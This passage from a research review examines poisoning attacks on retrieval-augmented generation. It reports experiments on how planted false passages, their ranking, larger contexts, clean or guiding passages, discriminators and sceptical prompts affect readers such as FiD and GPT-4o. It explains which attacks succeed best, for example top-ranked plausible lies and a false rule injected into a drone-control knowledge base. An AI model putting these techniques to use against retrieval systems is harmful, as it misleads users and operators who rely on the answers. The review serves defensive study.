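Dilution clearly occurred here, but with only a tenth of the context poisoned, the reader still gave the attacker's answer to 41% of questions. That is far above chance. When Zou and colleagues planted texts that the retriever found but that made no false claim, the target answer appeared for 1% to 6% of HotpotQA questions. Each result rests on 100 targeted questions, so the 41% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

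The two studies may differ because of which passages the larger context added. At k = 5, Zou and colleagues' reader often had no passage stating the true answer, and raising k to 50 could supply several. On NQ-1500, the first passage containing the answer ranked eighth on average, so raising k from 10 to 100 mostly added repetition. Adding correct passages where there were none is likely to counter the poison more than adding to those already there.

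The 41% is also compatible with a fairly modest number of passages stating the right answer. If ASR equaled the poisoned passages' share of the support in the weighted-support model, five poisoned passages and about seven answer-bearing passages of equal weight would give an ASR of 41%. If each poisoned passage scored one unit higher than each answer-bearing passage, the same ASR would require about twenty answer-bearing passages. Zou and colleagues did not report how many of the 45 clean passages stated the right answer, so we cannot use these numbers to decide between the hypotheses.

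The ASR also doesn't show how many of the other 59% of questions the reader answered correctly, so a larger context could have prevented the attacker's answer more often than it restored the correct one.

### More planted texts

An attacker can respond to a larger context by planting more poisoned texts. With five passages retrieved per question, Zou and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose with the number of planted texts until there were five, then stayed high. The context had no room for more. When they retrieved 50 passages, the rate rose further as they planted more than five.

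They also directly set how many of the five passages in the context were poisoned. ASR increased with this number and was very high when more than three were poisoned. With fewer, the reader could still answer some questions from the clean passages.

A weaker version of the attack gives a rough idea of what happens when only some of the retrieved passages are poisoned. Its texts made the same false claims but matched the questions less closely, so the retriever missed many of them. On *Natural Questions*, an average of 48% of the five retrieved passages were poisoned, and ASR was 69%. On MS-MARCO, whose corpus consists of web pages, the figures were 36% and 57%. In both cases, ASR was higher than the share of poisoned passages. These are averages over questions with different numbers of poisoned passages, so they do not show the effect of any particular number.

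Enlarging the corpus, rather than the context, made almost no difference to the attack's success. When Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on *Natural Questions* with 21 million Wikipedia passages instead of 2.7 million, the attack success rate fell only from 97% to 95%. The added passages seldom ranked above the planted ones, so few reached the reader model.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that attacks became much less effective when the corpus contained more varied and redundant texts giving the correct answer. The weighted-support hypothesis predicts this result, because such texts compete directly with the poisoned ones. However, some attacks that optimised each poisoned text individually still had a high success rate.

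### One false rule in a small collection

All the attacks on GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 above targeted questions chosen in advance. Xu and colleagues distinguish these from attacks on unknown future questions, which need a passage that the retriever will return for many different questions. This is difficult in a large encyclopedia but may be easy in a small, specialised collection.

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, tested a system that controls simulated military drones and ground vehicles. For each command, the system retrieves three rules from a collection of 60 and passes them to a language model. The attacker could add rules and knew how the retriever represented text, but did not know the commands.

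A false rule added to the corpus ordered every vehicle to the north gate. For a command to secure all the gates, its similarity score was 0.8436, while the highest-scoring genuine rule, which required at least one vehicle at each gate, scored 0.8315. The false rule also ranked third for a command about an unknown vehicle at the west gate. It was one of 61 rules, but it reached the context for 17 of 20 test commands (85%).

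Solanki and colleagues measured exposure, counting a mission as failed whenever a poisoned rule entered the context, whether or not the vehicles then did anything different. Their 85% figure is therefore not comparable with the attack success rate in Zou and colleagues' experiments.

The average number of poisoned rules in the context levelled off at 2.65 once the attacker had added between five and twenty, because the context held only three rules. A context of ten would have room for at least five clean rules if the attacker had added five, but an attacker who had added twenty could in principle fill it. Only a few of the collection's 60 rules are likely to be relevant to any one command, so enlarging the context would soon stop adding clean rules that contradict the false one.

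## Experiments that alter some of a fusion-in-decoder reader's hundred passages

Researchers who alter passages after retrieval can study how much false passages harm the reader's answers separately from how often such passages are retrieved. They know which of the hundred passages are false, and every question they test comes with at least one.

The main experiments of this kind date from 2021 to 2023. Most use fusion-in-decoder (FiD) readers built on T5, a language model from 2020. Chen and colleagues used a version with 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer models.

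### Swapping one answer for another

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced the usual method, called entity substitution. Their software picks out questions whose accepted answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. In the standard version, it replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity of the same type, drawn at random from the answers to other questions. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917, for example, it replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and left the rest of the text unchanged.

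The swapped text is slightly worse than the original. In a check of 80 to 100 examples, human graders judged 84% of the swapped passages grammatical, compared with 98% of the originals. They identified the intended answer 82% of the time with the swapped passages and 91% with the originals.

The test uses only questions that the reader answered correctly before the swap. Afterwards, the reader can give the original answer, the substitute or something else. If pₒ is the share of original answers and pₛ the share of substitutes, the memorization ratio is

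$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

A reader that still gives the original answer when no passage contains it is probably using knowledge stored in its parameters. On *Natural Questions*, a reader that received a single passage gave the original answer 17% of the time, the substitute 47% of the time, and something else 36% of the time. Counting only the cases where it gave the original or the substitute, it gave the original 27% of the time. Longpre and colleagues examined by hand 40 of the answers that were neither and found that the reader had made up nearly half of them.

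Entity substitution imitates an attacker who edits existing pages. It removes a true passage as well as adding a false one, so it probably overstates the harm from adding the same number of new false passages. Suppose the true passages have a total weight of 10 in the reader's decision, and the best of them contributes 4. Altering that passage leaves 6 for the true answer and 4 for the false one, so the false answer has 40% of the support. Planting a new false passage of weight 4 leaves all 10 in place, so the false answer has only 29%.

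### Readers trained on more passages rely less on memory

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with FiD readers that they trained and tested on between 1 and 100 passages. They altered the answer in every passage that mentioned it. The memorization ratio fell sharply after the first few passages:

| Passages in training and testing | *Natural Questions* | *TriviaQA* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.1% | 34.8% |
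| 5 | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 14.5% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Most of this fall comes from training on more passages, not from reading more at test time. When the reader trained on 100 passages received only one, its ratio was 1.5% on *Natural Questions* and 13.3% on *TriviaQA*, still far below that of the reader trained on one. This is probably because the top passage contains the answer to less than half of the *Natural Questions*, so a reader trained on that passage alone must often answer from memory, while a reader trained on a hundred seldom has to. Longpre and colleagues had similarly found that readers trained on lower-ranked passages, which contain the answer less often, relied more on memory.

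Relying on passages is useful when facts change, but it leaves a reader with little defence when all the passages support the same false answer. When every mention of the original answer in its hundred passages was replaced with a substitute, FiD gave the original answer to only 2.4% of the *Natural Questions* and the substitute to 64.5%.

Longpre and colleagues treated memorization as a fault and tried to reduce it by adding altered passages to the training data, with the substitute marked as the correct answer. On development questions whose answers also occur in the training data, the memorization ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. On unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers, accuracy rose from an exact match (EM) of 32.9 to 40.0. But training a reader to accept corrections this way also trains it to accept falsehoods, because the two look the same in a passage.

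Larger models may rely more on memorized answers. With one passage per question, the memorization ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the readers grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that their low ratios will not hold for models that store much more knowledge in their parameters.

### When half of the true passages become false

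A real attacker rarely controls every passage, so Chen and colleagues also tested the fusion-in-decoder reader trained on 100 passages with only some of them altered. When they altered a random half of the passages containing the answer, the reader gave the original answer to 52% of questions in *Natural Questions* and the substitute to 25%. On *TriviaQA*, it gave the original answer to 59% and the substitute to 15%.

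The reader gave the original answer clearly more often than the altered one, although equal numbers of passages supported each. In the weighted-support model, an even split produces a tie if all passages score the same. If we treat the answer frequencies as shares of support, the altered passages behaved as though they scored about 0.7 lower than the unaltered ones on *Natural Questions* and about 1.4 lower on *TriviaQA*.

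Two smaller sets of *Natural Questions* show how answers changed with the share of passages altered. One consists of 448 ambiguous questions with several valid answers, and the other of questions whose answers do not occur in the training data:

| Answer-bearing passages altered | Ambiguous: original answer | Ambiguous: substitute | Unfamiliar: original answer | Unfamiliar: substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
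| 25% | 74.9% | 6.4% | 67.4% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 51.8% | 24.7% | 45.5% | 27.5% |
| 75% | 27.9% | 43.0% | 21.9% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 2.4% | 65.3% | 0.0% | 68.1% |

When a quarter of the passages were altered, the reader stopped giving the original answer to 25% of the ambiguous questions. It gave the substitute answer to only 6% of the questions and some other answer to the remaining 19%. The fall in exact match (EM) was therefore about four times the attack success rate (ASR).

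### Why the original answer has an advantage

Chen and colleagues attribute the original answer's advantage to parametric knowledge, which they think the reader uses to break ties between passages. The experiment's design favours the original answer. The reader had already answered every question correctly, so it may have stored many of the answers in its parameters, while the substitute was a random entity with no such support. A poisoned passage about a recent or obscure fact would mislead the reader more easily.

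To test this explanation, they compared questions with familiar and unfamiliar answers. With half of the passages altered, the memorization ratio on *Natural Questions* was 70.9% for answers that occur in the training data and 61.8% for those that do not. Memorized training answers therefore explain only part of the advantage. On the questions with unfamiliar answers, the reader never gave the original answer when all the passages were altered, yet preferred it by 45.5% to 27.5% when half were.

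Chen and colleagues lean towards the view that the reader's knowledge may be too weak to produce the answer unaided but strong enough to favour it over an implausible rival. The altered passages may also be less convincing in themselves, because a random swap can be absurd. One swap made "Heartbreak Hotel" the team that the Lions, an American football team, played at Thanksgiving. On *TriviaQA*, the reader chose the substitute over the original answer only 52.6% of the time, even when every mention of the original was altered.

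More believable substitutes had mixed effects. Chen and colleagues replaced the original answer to each of the 448 ambiguous questions with another valid one. With three-quarters of the passages altered, the reader gave the substitute 46% of the time, compared with 43% for a random entity. On about 50 questions whose answers had changed over time, the reader gave the newer answer 44% of the time and a random entity only 14%. An attacker might do better with a plausible lie than with a random entity, but the second set is too small to show by how much.

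### Four passages at the top

Besides altering randomly chosen passages, Chen and colleagues altered the top quarter of the answer-bearing passages, ranked either by retrieval score or by how much attention the reader gave them. With either ranking, the attack succeeded on about 30% of questions, compared with 8% when they altered a random quarter.

On *Natural Questions*, about 17 of the hundred passages mention the answer, so a quarter of them is about four. Both conditions had the same context size and the same numbers of false and true passages, so they should have done equal damage if harm depended only on the pollution rate or only on the number of poisoned passages. The weighted-support hypothesis predicts the difference because the top passages carry more weight. Altering the top four also did at least as much damage as altering a random half of the passages that mention the answer,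 about eight, which produced the substitute answer on 25% of the questions.

Choosing which passages to alter by their retrieval score worked about as well as choosing them by the reader's attention. An attacker cannot see the reader's attention, but can write a passage that matches the question closely enough to get a high retrieval score.

The experiment described earlier, which left only the most-attended passage intact, tested the opposite case. Chen and colleagues also ran it with the top three and the top five passages left unaltered:

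| Top passages left intact | *Natural Questions*: original | *Natural Questions*: substitute | *TriviaQA*: original | *TriviaQA*: substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41.3% | 33.1% | 41.4% | 36.6% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 12.4% | 66.4% | 19.9% |
| 5 | 78.5% | 6.0% | 77.1% | 12.7% |

On an average *Natural Questions* question, the reader saw up to three true passages and about fourteen false ones, yet it gave the true answer more than five times as often as the false one. These figures somewhat overstate its resistance to false passages. Some questions probably have five or fewer passages containing the answer, so when five were left intact, there may have been none to alter. The reader's memory also favored the original answer, as did the more natural text in which it appeared.

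A few passages at the top can therefore outweigh many further down, whether the top ones are true or false. Retrieving more passages adds them at the bottom of the list, so going from 20 to 100 is unlikely to correct the answer when the top passages are false. Low-ranked poison is also unlikely to mislead the reader when the top passages are true. An attacker needs to get poisoned passages ranked near the top, and retrieving more passages does not prevent that.

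### Denials count as support

Adding clean passages can help only if the reader can distinguish passages that support an answer from those that only mention it. Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the verb instead of the answer, so that the Buffalo Bills "did not win", "might win" or "will win" their division in 1995. None of these sentences supports 1995 as the date of a past win.

The changes usually didn't alter FiD's answer. On questions where the researchers could edit every sentence containing the answer, FiD still gave that answer 71% of the time after they negated the sentences, 84% after they added "might" or "may", and 87% after they changed the sentences to the future tense. FiD seems to pick an entity of the expected type that appears near words that match the question.

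Negating the true answer had little effect on the reader. If the same holds for a false answer, dilution could be weaker still, because a clean passage that corrects a false claim usually repeats it. An article explaining that the Bills did not win in 1936 would then add to the support for 1936.

The reader's confidence is a poor sign of conflict among its passages, so an operator could not rely on low confidence to find the poisoned questions. On *Natural Questions*, the probability that FiD assigned to the correct answer fell in only 48% to 52% of cases after a swap, and this share was nearly the same whether a quarter of the passages or all of them were altered.

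### Poisoning one Wikipedia article

An attacker who edits Wikipedia changes a whole article at a time, and one article can supply several of the retrieved passages. Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, simulated such edits. They gave the reader 100 passages per question, selected between 1 and 100 of the articles those passages came from, and used entity substitution on every passage from the selected articles. They tested FiD and ATLAS, a later reader that also combines passages in its decoder but is trained together with its retriever.

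They counted only questions that the reader had answered correctly without poisoning, so EM starts at 100% by construction. Without any defence, it fell as follows:

| Articles poisoned | FiD, *Natural Questions* | FiD, *TriviaQA* | ATLAS, *Natural Questions* | ATLAS, *TriviaQA* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.1 | 87.0 | 69.4 | 91.6 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 79.4 | 55.4 | 81.6 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 66.9 |
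| 10 | 9.3 | 49.4 | 24.3 | 53.6 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 31.6 | 14.4 | 43.9 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 20.2 | 9.7 | 32.6 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 13.8 | 7.8 | 29.3 |

Poisoning one article made FiD lose half of its correct answers on *Natural Questions*, even though it read a hundred passages. Poisoning a second lowered accuracy by another 17 points, and each later article had a smaller effect. This steep initial drop is consistent with FiD depending on a few passages, especially if they come from the same article. When Weller and colleagues poisoned passages at random instead, accuracy declined more slowly.

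It took ten poisoned articles on *TriviaQA* to do as much damage as one did on *Natural Questions*. Weller and colleagues found many more passages containing the answer on *TriviaQA*, so more true evidence probably remained after the first few edits. A larger context can help here if the extra passages come from different articles and state the answer clearly, since more passages from the same edited page would only repeat the false answer.

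The losses level off near 40 poisoned articles because the hundred passages come from far fewer than a hundred articles. If about 40 articles supply all the passages, an average of 2.5 each, poisoning more articles has almost no further effect.

Accuracy never reached zero, even with all the articles poisoned. Weller and colleagues examined 20 of the *TriviaQA* questions that FiD still answered correctly. In 65% of them, the correct answer was nowhere in the passages, so FiD must have learned it in training. Most of these questions were easy, such as which country Dubrovnik is in. In the other 35%, the software that replaced the answers had missed a version of the correct one. For a question about a dance craze named after a city in South Carolina, it replaced phrases such as "Charleston dance" but left "Charleston", which FiD copied.

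These figures measure lost accuracy, not how often the reader gave the attacker's answer. Weller and colleagues then tested a defence that searches again with reworded questions and compares the resulting answers.

### Training a reader to recognise altered passages

If a larger context does not protect the reader, training it to recognize altered passages might. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, added a discriminator to FiD. This small network takes the encoded form of each passage and estimates whether somebody has altered it. They trained it together with the reader on passages with entity substitutions. This training pushes the encoder to mark suspicious passages in its output, and the decoder, which still receives every passage, can then give the marked ones less influence.

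The training data resembles that of Longpre and colleagues but teaches the opposite lesson, since the substitute now counts as wrong.

For testing, Hong and colleagues used only the top five passages, to match the limited input of GPT-3.5. On 1,830 questions from *Natural Questions*, EM was as follows:

| Share of all passages altered | FiD | FiD with discriminator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.2 |
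| 15% | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 45.6 |
| 35% | 30.6 | 36.4 |

Only about half of the passages contained an answer that the software could alter, so altering 35% of all passages meant changing roughly three-quarters of that half. The discriminator recovered between 18% and 26% of the lost accuracy, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean passages. When 25% of passages were altered, 96% of those it flagged were false, but it missed about a third of the false ones.

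Because FiD encodes each passage separately, the discriminator cannot detect that one passage contradicts the others, whether there are four or ninety-nine. It can use only parametric knowledge or oddities within the passage. Entity substitution often leaves such oddities. In one example, it changed the name of the founder of Victoria's Secret from Roy Raymond to Patrick Denham but left his wife's name as Gaye Raymond. Hong and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in 27.5% of the swapped passages they checked.

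A detector that learns these traces may fail on better forgeries. Chen and colleagues had found a similar problem with a separate classifier they trained to recognise when passages conflict. It scored 98.6% on new conflicts made by random substitution, but only 13.6% when the passages supported two valid answers to an ambiguous question.

Hong and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write more natural false passages, and retrained the discriminator on similar passages written by the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. On a sample of 256 questions from *Natural Questions*, the gains shrank to between 1.2 and 2.3 points. That is a difference of three to six questions, which could be due to chance. On a sample of 256 from *TriviaQA*, the gains were between 4.7 and 12.2 points.

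Hong and colleagues also added the discriminator's classifications of the entity-swapped passages to the prompt of a GPT-3.5 reader, which raised EM on the full test set by about four points at each level of alteration. Asking GPT-3.5 to find the false passages on its own helped less. But with 35% of the passages altered, GPT-3.5 scored only 28.6 even with the discriminator's output, compared with 36.8 when it answered without any passages.

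## Experiments that vary the mix of passages given to prompted models

Unlike a fusion-in-decoder reader, a prompted reader could detect that one passage conflicts with the rest while still interpreting them, which might make additional clean passages more useful. Several researchers have tested this idea by choosing the passages themselves instead of using a retriever.

Su and colleagues ran the most systematic tests, using six models from 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3. For each question, the model chose between the correct answer, the attacker's answer and "I don't know". The score, F1, combines precision (the share of its answers that were correct) with recall (the share of all questions that it answered correctly):

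$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 50 right has an F1 of 50. If it gets the same 50 right but declines to answer the other 50, its F1 is 67. Abstaining therefore lowers F1, but by less than a wrong answer does.

### One poisoned passage among more clean ones

Su and colleagues first gave each model ten passages and raised the number of poisoned ones from one to five. F1 fell for all six models. They then kept a single poisoned passage and added clean ones from the corpus in the order the retriever ranked them. F1 stayed nearly flat on *Natural Questions* and two other question sets.

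Together, the two results count against the pollution-rate hypothesis. One poisoned passage out of two and five out of ten both give a pollution rate of 50%. If the flat curve extends down to two passages, one poisoned passage out of two does about as much harm as one out of ten, and much less than five out of ten.

Su and colleagues took the flat curve as support for the absolute-number hypothesis. But their clean passages were simply the ones the retriever ranked highest, and the curve would also be flat if few of those passages stated the correct answer.

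Their tests with a single passage support this second reading. The table gives F1 on *Natural Questions* when the model received no passage, the highest-ranked clean passage, a poisoned passage, or a "guiding" passage that a language model had written to state the correct answer directly:

| Model | No passage | Clean passage | Poisoned passage | Guiding passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.5 | 87.4 | 49.0 | 98.0 |
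| GPT-4 Turbo | 94.4 | 72.5 | 35.5 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.4 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.8 | 77.3 | 37.4 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.3 | 83.9 | 51.0 | 98.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.4 | 71.0 | 59.4 | 93.8 |

Every model did worse with the clean passage than with no passage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's whole loss came from abstaining. It answered only 55% of the questions, but all of those answers were correct. If the top-ranked clean passage often lacks the answer, lower-ranked clean passages are unlikely to add much support for the correct answer.

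The question about the number of episodes in the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* shows how this happens. Su and colleagues planted five passages giving 24 instead of 23, and four of them reached the top ten. None of the six clean passages gave the number for season four. One listed 24 episodes for season one, which a careless reader could take as support for the false answer.

### Adding passages that state the correct answer

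Su and colleagues recovered much of the lost F1 by adding guiding passages to the poisoned ones. The benefit was largest when there were many poisoned passages.

Guiding passages raised F1, while ordinary clean ones barely changed it. Neither the absolute-number hypothesis nor the pollution-rate hypothesis predicts this difference.

The weighted-support model can account for all three results if parametric knowledge also counts as support for the correct answer. These models need that addition, since they answered most of the questions correctly without any passages. With M for the weight of parametric knowledge, the wrong answer's share of the support is

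$$\frac{m\,e^{d}}{m\,e^{d} + g + M}.$$

Suppose that every passage supporting either answer has a weight of 1, and that M is 2. The wrong answer then has 33% of the support with one poisoned passage and 71% with five. Passages that support neither answer don't change these shares. Adding four guiding passages lowers them to 14% and 45%, so the guiding passages help more, in percentage points, when there is more poison. The weights are invented, but Su and colleagues found the same pattern.

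Guiding passages are an unusually strong remedy because a language model wrote them for the exact question, just as it wrote the poisoned ones. Few operators will have such passages in their corpus, and an encyclopedia entry that mentions the answer in its third paragraph would probably help less.

### Up to five correct documents against one false one

In a more realistic test, several ordinary documents agree on the correct answer. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) planted one false document in a collection of biomedical literature and varied the number of documents that gave the correct answer in different words. The reader, GPT-4o mini, received five documents each time. A second language model judged whether the reader gave the wrong answer that the false document was planted to produce.

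In the easier version of the attack, the false document misstates one chosen fact, while in the harder version it has to mislead the reader on any question users ask about the document's subject.

| Correct documents in the collection | Attack success, one chosen fact | Attack success, whole document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 78.34% | 46.77% |
| 5 | 63.04% | 37.60% |

Attack success fell at every step as the number of correct documents in the collection rose from one to five. This is the clearest evidence that correct passages dilute the effect of poisoned ones on a prompted model, because the context size and the number of false documents stayed the same. But with five correct documents, the model still gave the false document's answer in most of the single-fact cases in which the retriever returned that document.

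The success rate fell less than the number of correct documents suggests. If we treat the success rate as the false document's share of the support, a rate of 78% against one correct document means that the false document had about 3.6 times the weight of the correct one. Four correct documents, the most that fit beside the false one in a context of five, should then have reduced the rate to about 48%. The actual rate was 63%, which is what we would expect from only about two correct documents.

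There are two likely reasons. The retriever may not have returned all the correct documents. The documents also repeated the same information, and a model may give repetition less weight than independent evidence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested the effect of repetition on yes-or-no questions by starting with one document on each side and adding more to one side. With Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrases of the same document lost influence faster than distinct documents did. The result was inconsistent in smaller models, where paraphrases sometimes had more influence than distinct documents.

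The attacker can add documents too. When Chen, He and colleagues planted five false documents alongside one correct source, the attack's success rate rose to 90.20% for a chosen fact and 53.90% for a whole document.

### A larger context also finds more poison

Chen, He and colleagues also varied the number of documents that GPT-4o mini received. They calculated attack success only over the trials in which the retriever returned the false document, so multiplying it by the retrieval rate gives the share of all trials in which the attack worked. For the attack on one chosen fact, the results were:

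| Context size (k) | False document retrieved | Success when retrieved | Success over all trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.34% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.10% | 58.5% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.78% | 59.7% |

The last column is flat because the retriever found the false document more often as k grew. The harder attack showed the same pattern, with success rates over all trials of 18.8%, 16.8% and 19.1%. The texts of Zou and colleagues, which Chen, He and colleagues tested for comparison, also showed it, with rates of 39.2%, 38.9% and 40.1%.

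Dilution probably protected the reader in some trials. The false document reached the reader in 757 of 1,000 trials at k = 5 and in 951 at k = 20. If the larger context had protected the reader in none of the 593 trials where the attack succeeded at k = 5, the attack could have succeeded in only 4 of the 194 newly exposed trials. That 2% rate seems too low for a document that misled the reader most of the time elsewhere. More likely, the larger context stopped the attack in some trials and let it succeed in about as many others.

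Exposure can rise less as k increases when the attacker plants more passages. Su and colleagues found that, with five planted per question, the retriever Contriever returned at least one for 85% of questions in *Natural Questions* at k = 5 and 96% at k = 20.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) includes a larger context among the defences it compares. Retrieving 10, 20 and 50 texts reduced an attack's ASR from 100% to 84%, 78% and 72% respectively. Zou and colleagues had reported a much larger fall with PaLM 2, to 41% at 50 passages. The difference may come from the reader or the questions, but it means the larger reduction can't be counted on. Poisoning tests that give a prompted reader hundreds of passages are hard to find.

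The wording of the poisoned passage also matters. In *DenialRAG* (2026), the attack success rate on Mistral-7B stayed between 87% and 93% however many clean passages surrounded the poisoned one.

### Lost answers, planted answers and abstentions

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured lost answers, planted answers and abstentions separately, using a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that received three passages and had instructions to answer only from them. Software altered names or numbers in the passages after retrieval, or inserted a negation. It could change a passage only if it found something suitable in it, and when Fasolino requested changes to the numbers in all three passages, it managed this in just 6% of cases. He therefore reported the results by how many passages the software had actually altered:

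| Passages altered | Fooled | Repeated the planted claim | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

Fasolino counts the model as fooled when it answers correctly with the clean passages but not with the altered ones, so switching from a correct answer to abstaining counts as being fooled. The other two columns cover all runs, including those in which the model was wrong with the clean passages.

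With all three passages altered, the model lost 72% of its correct answers, but only 15% of its responses contained the planted claim. The attack was therefore much more effective at stopping the system from answering than at making it repeat a particular falsehood. The model also declined to commit to an answer in 57.6% of the responses that repeated a planted claim, so an abstention does not prove that it rejected the false text.

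The rise from 35.7% to 72.0% reflects more than the number of altered passages. The questions with three alterable passages may differ from those with one, and each alteration removed a true passage as well as adding a false one. There were only 37 distinct questions, and the 95% confidence interval for 72.0% runs from 51.5% to 92.0%.

An earlier version of the same study had a programming error that left one altered passage in its supposedly clean baseline. Fasolino withdrew several conclusions, including the advice to retrieve more passages. Every run used three passages, so the study provides no evidence for or against using more.

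It does show that instructions can stop a model from using its parametric knowledge to counter what it retrieves. When given no passages and told to use its own knowledge, the model answered correctly 83.7% of the time. When given three true but irrelevant passages and told to use only those, it abstained in all 147 runs. Adding clean passages that lack the answer can't lead a model with such instructions back to the correct answer.

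Other small models abstain less and repeat the planted answer more. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examined 2,350 cases in which versions of Qwen, Phi and Llama answered instead of abstaining after receiving misleading text. The models gave the planted answer in 59.6% of these cases, another wrong answer in 36.2%, and the correct answer in 4.3%.

### Clean, mixed and poisoned sets of three

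Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions. She kept only the questions that each model answered correctly without passages, 74 for GPT-4o and 49 for Llama. Each model then received three passages, and she recorded how often it no longer gave the correct answer:

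| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 clean | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 2 clean, 1 misleading | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 1 clean, 2 misleading | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 misleading | 56.8% | 56.3% |

In the first row, clean Wikipedia passages alone caused GPT-4o to miss more than a third of the questions it could answer without them. Replacing one of these passages with a misleading one caused it to miss only about three more questions out of 74.

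The first misleading passage barely lowered accuracy, but it made GPT-4o's wrong answers more confident. Yigit-Sert rated the confidence of each wrong answer by hand, from 0 for a hedged answer to 2 for a definite one. GPT-4o's average rose by 1.165 when one passage was misleading and by 1.607 when all three were. Because the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with clean passages can have averaged no more than about 0.4. Most of those answers must have been hesitant, perhaps because the passages did not settle the question, while its wrong answers with misleading passages were confident.

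A majority of good documents did not guarantee a good answer in a larger test either. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, assembled 500 questions with an average of 5.53 documents each, of which 3.84 supported a valid answer and the rest were false or irrelevant. The best standard system, using Llama 3.3 70B, reached an exact-match score of 32.60. Most of the questions were ambiguous and the system had to find several valid answers, so misinformation explains only part of the low score. Scores fell as the documents were divided more unevenly among the answers.

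### Instructions to doubt the passages

Su and colleagues also tested whether a sceptical instruction could do what extra passages did not. It let the model declare the context wrong or misleading and answer from its own judgment. For comparison, another instruction told the model to trust the context. With one poisoned passage on *Natural Questions*, F1 was:

| Model | Neutral | Sceptical | Trusting |
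| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.5 | 79.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8 | 86.0 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.4 | 44.0 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.0 | 65.0 | 21.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4 | 87.4 | 18.5 |

A single change to the instruction helped the stronger models far more than adding clean passages did. With a guiding passage, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 fell only from 98 to 96, and Claude's rose slightly. Claude improved on poisoned passages partly because it abstained less: the share of questions it answered correctly rose from 49% to 87%, while its precision rose only from 75% to 88%.

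Scepticism works by letting the model fall back on knowledge from its training, but it made GPT-3.5 worse, and even GPT-4o still scored below the 95.4 it reached without passages. A model may have no such knowledge about a recent event or a company's internal policy. The multiple-choice format also helped, because the correct answer was always among the options.

The choice of retriever also affected F1. With five planted passages and a context of ten, GPT-4 Turbo scored lowest, 44.9, with Contriever and a neutral instruction. Changing only the retriever raised its F1 to 60.0. It scored highest, 78.0, with a version of DPR and a sceptical instruction.

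### What extra clean passages cost

A drawback of retrieving more passages is that it can lower accuracy on questions that nobody has attacked. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave increasing numbers of *Natural Questions* passages to four models, including Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a strong retriever, accuracy first rose and then levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, a weaker retriever in this test, accuracy mostly kept rising or fell only slightly.

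The researchers attribute the fall in accuracy to hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant but do not contain the answer. To isolate their effect, they gave each model one passage containing the answer and added increasing numbers of passages without it. Accuracy generally fell, and it fell further when the added passages came from a stronger retriever. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with randomly chosen passages but not with hard negatives. A stronger retriever therefore finds the answer more often, but the other passages it returns are more misleading.

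In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) found that models had more difficulty when the text came from more documents, even when the length of the context and the position of the useful information were kept constant. Longer contexts also cause problems. In *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), only a handful of the newest models kept their accuracy steady above 64,000 tokens.

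Jin and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by placing the highest-ranked passages at the beginning and end of the context, which models tend to attend to more than the middle. This reordering helped most when there were many passages. It could do harm on a poisoned corpus, because a planted passage that ranked first would get one of those positions.

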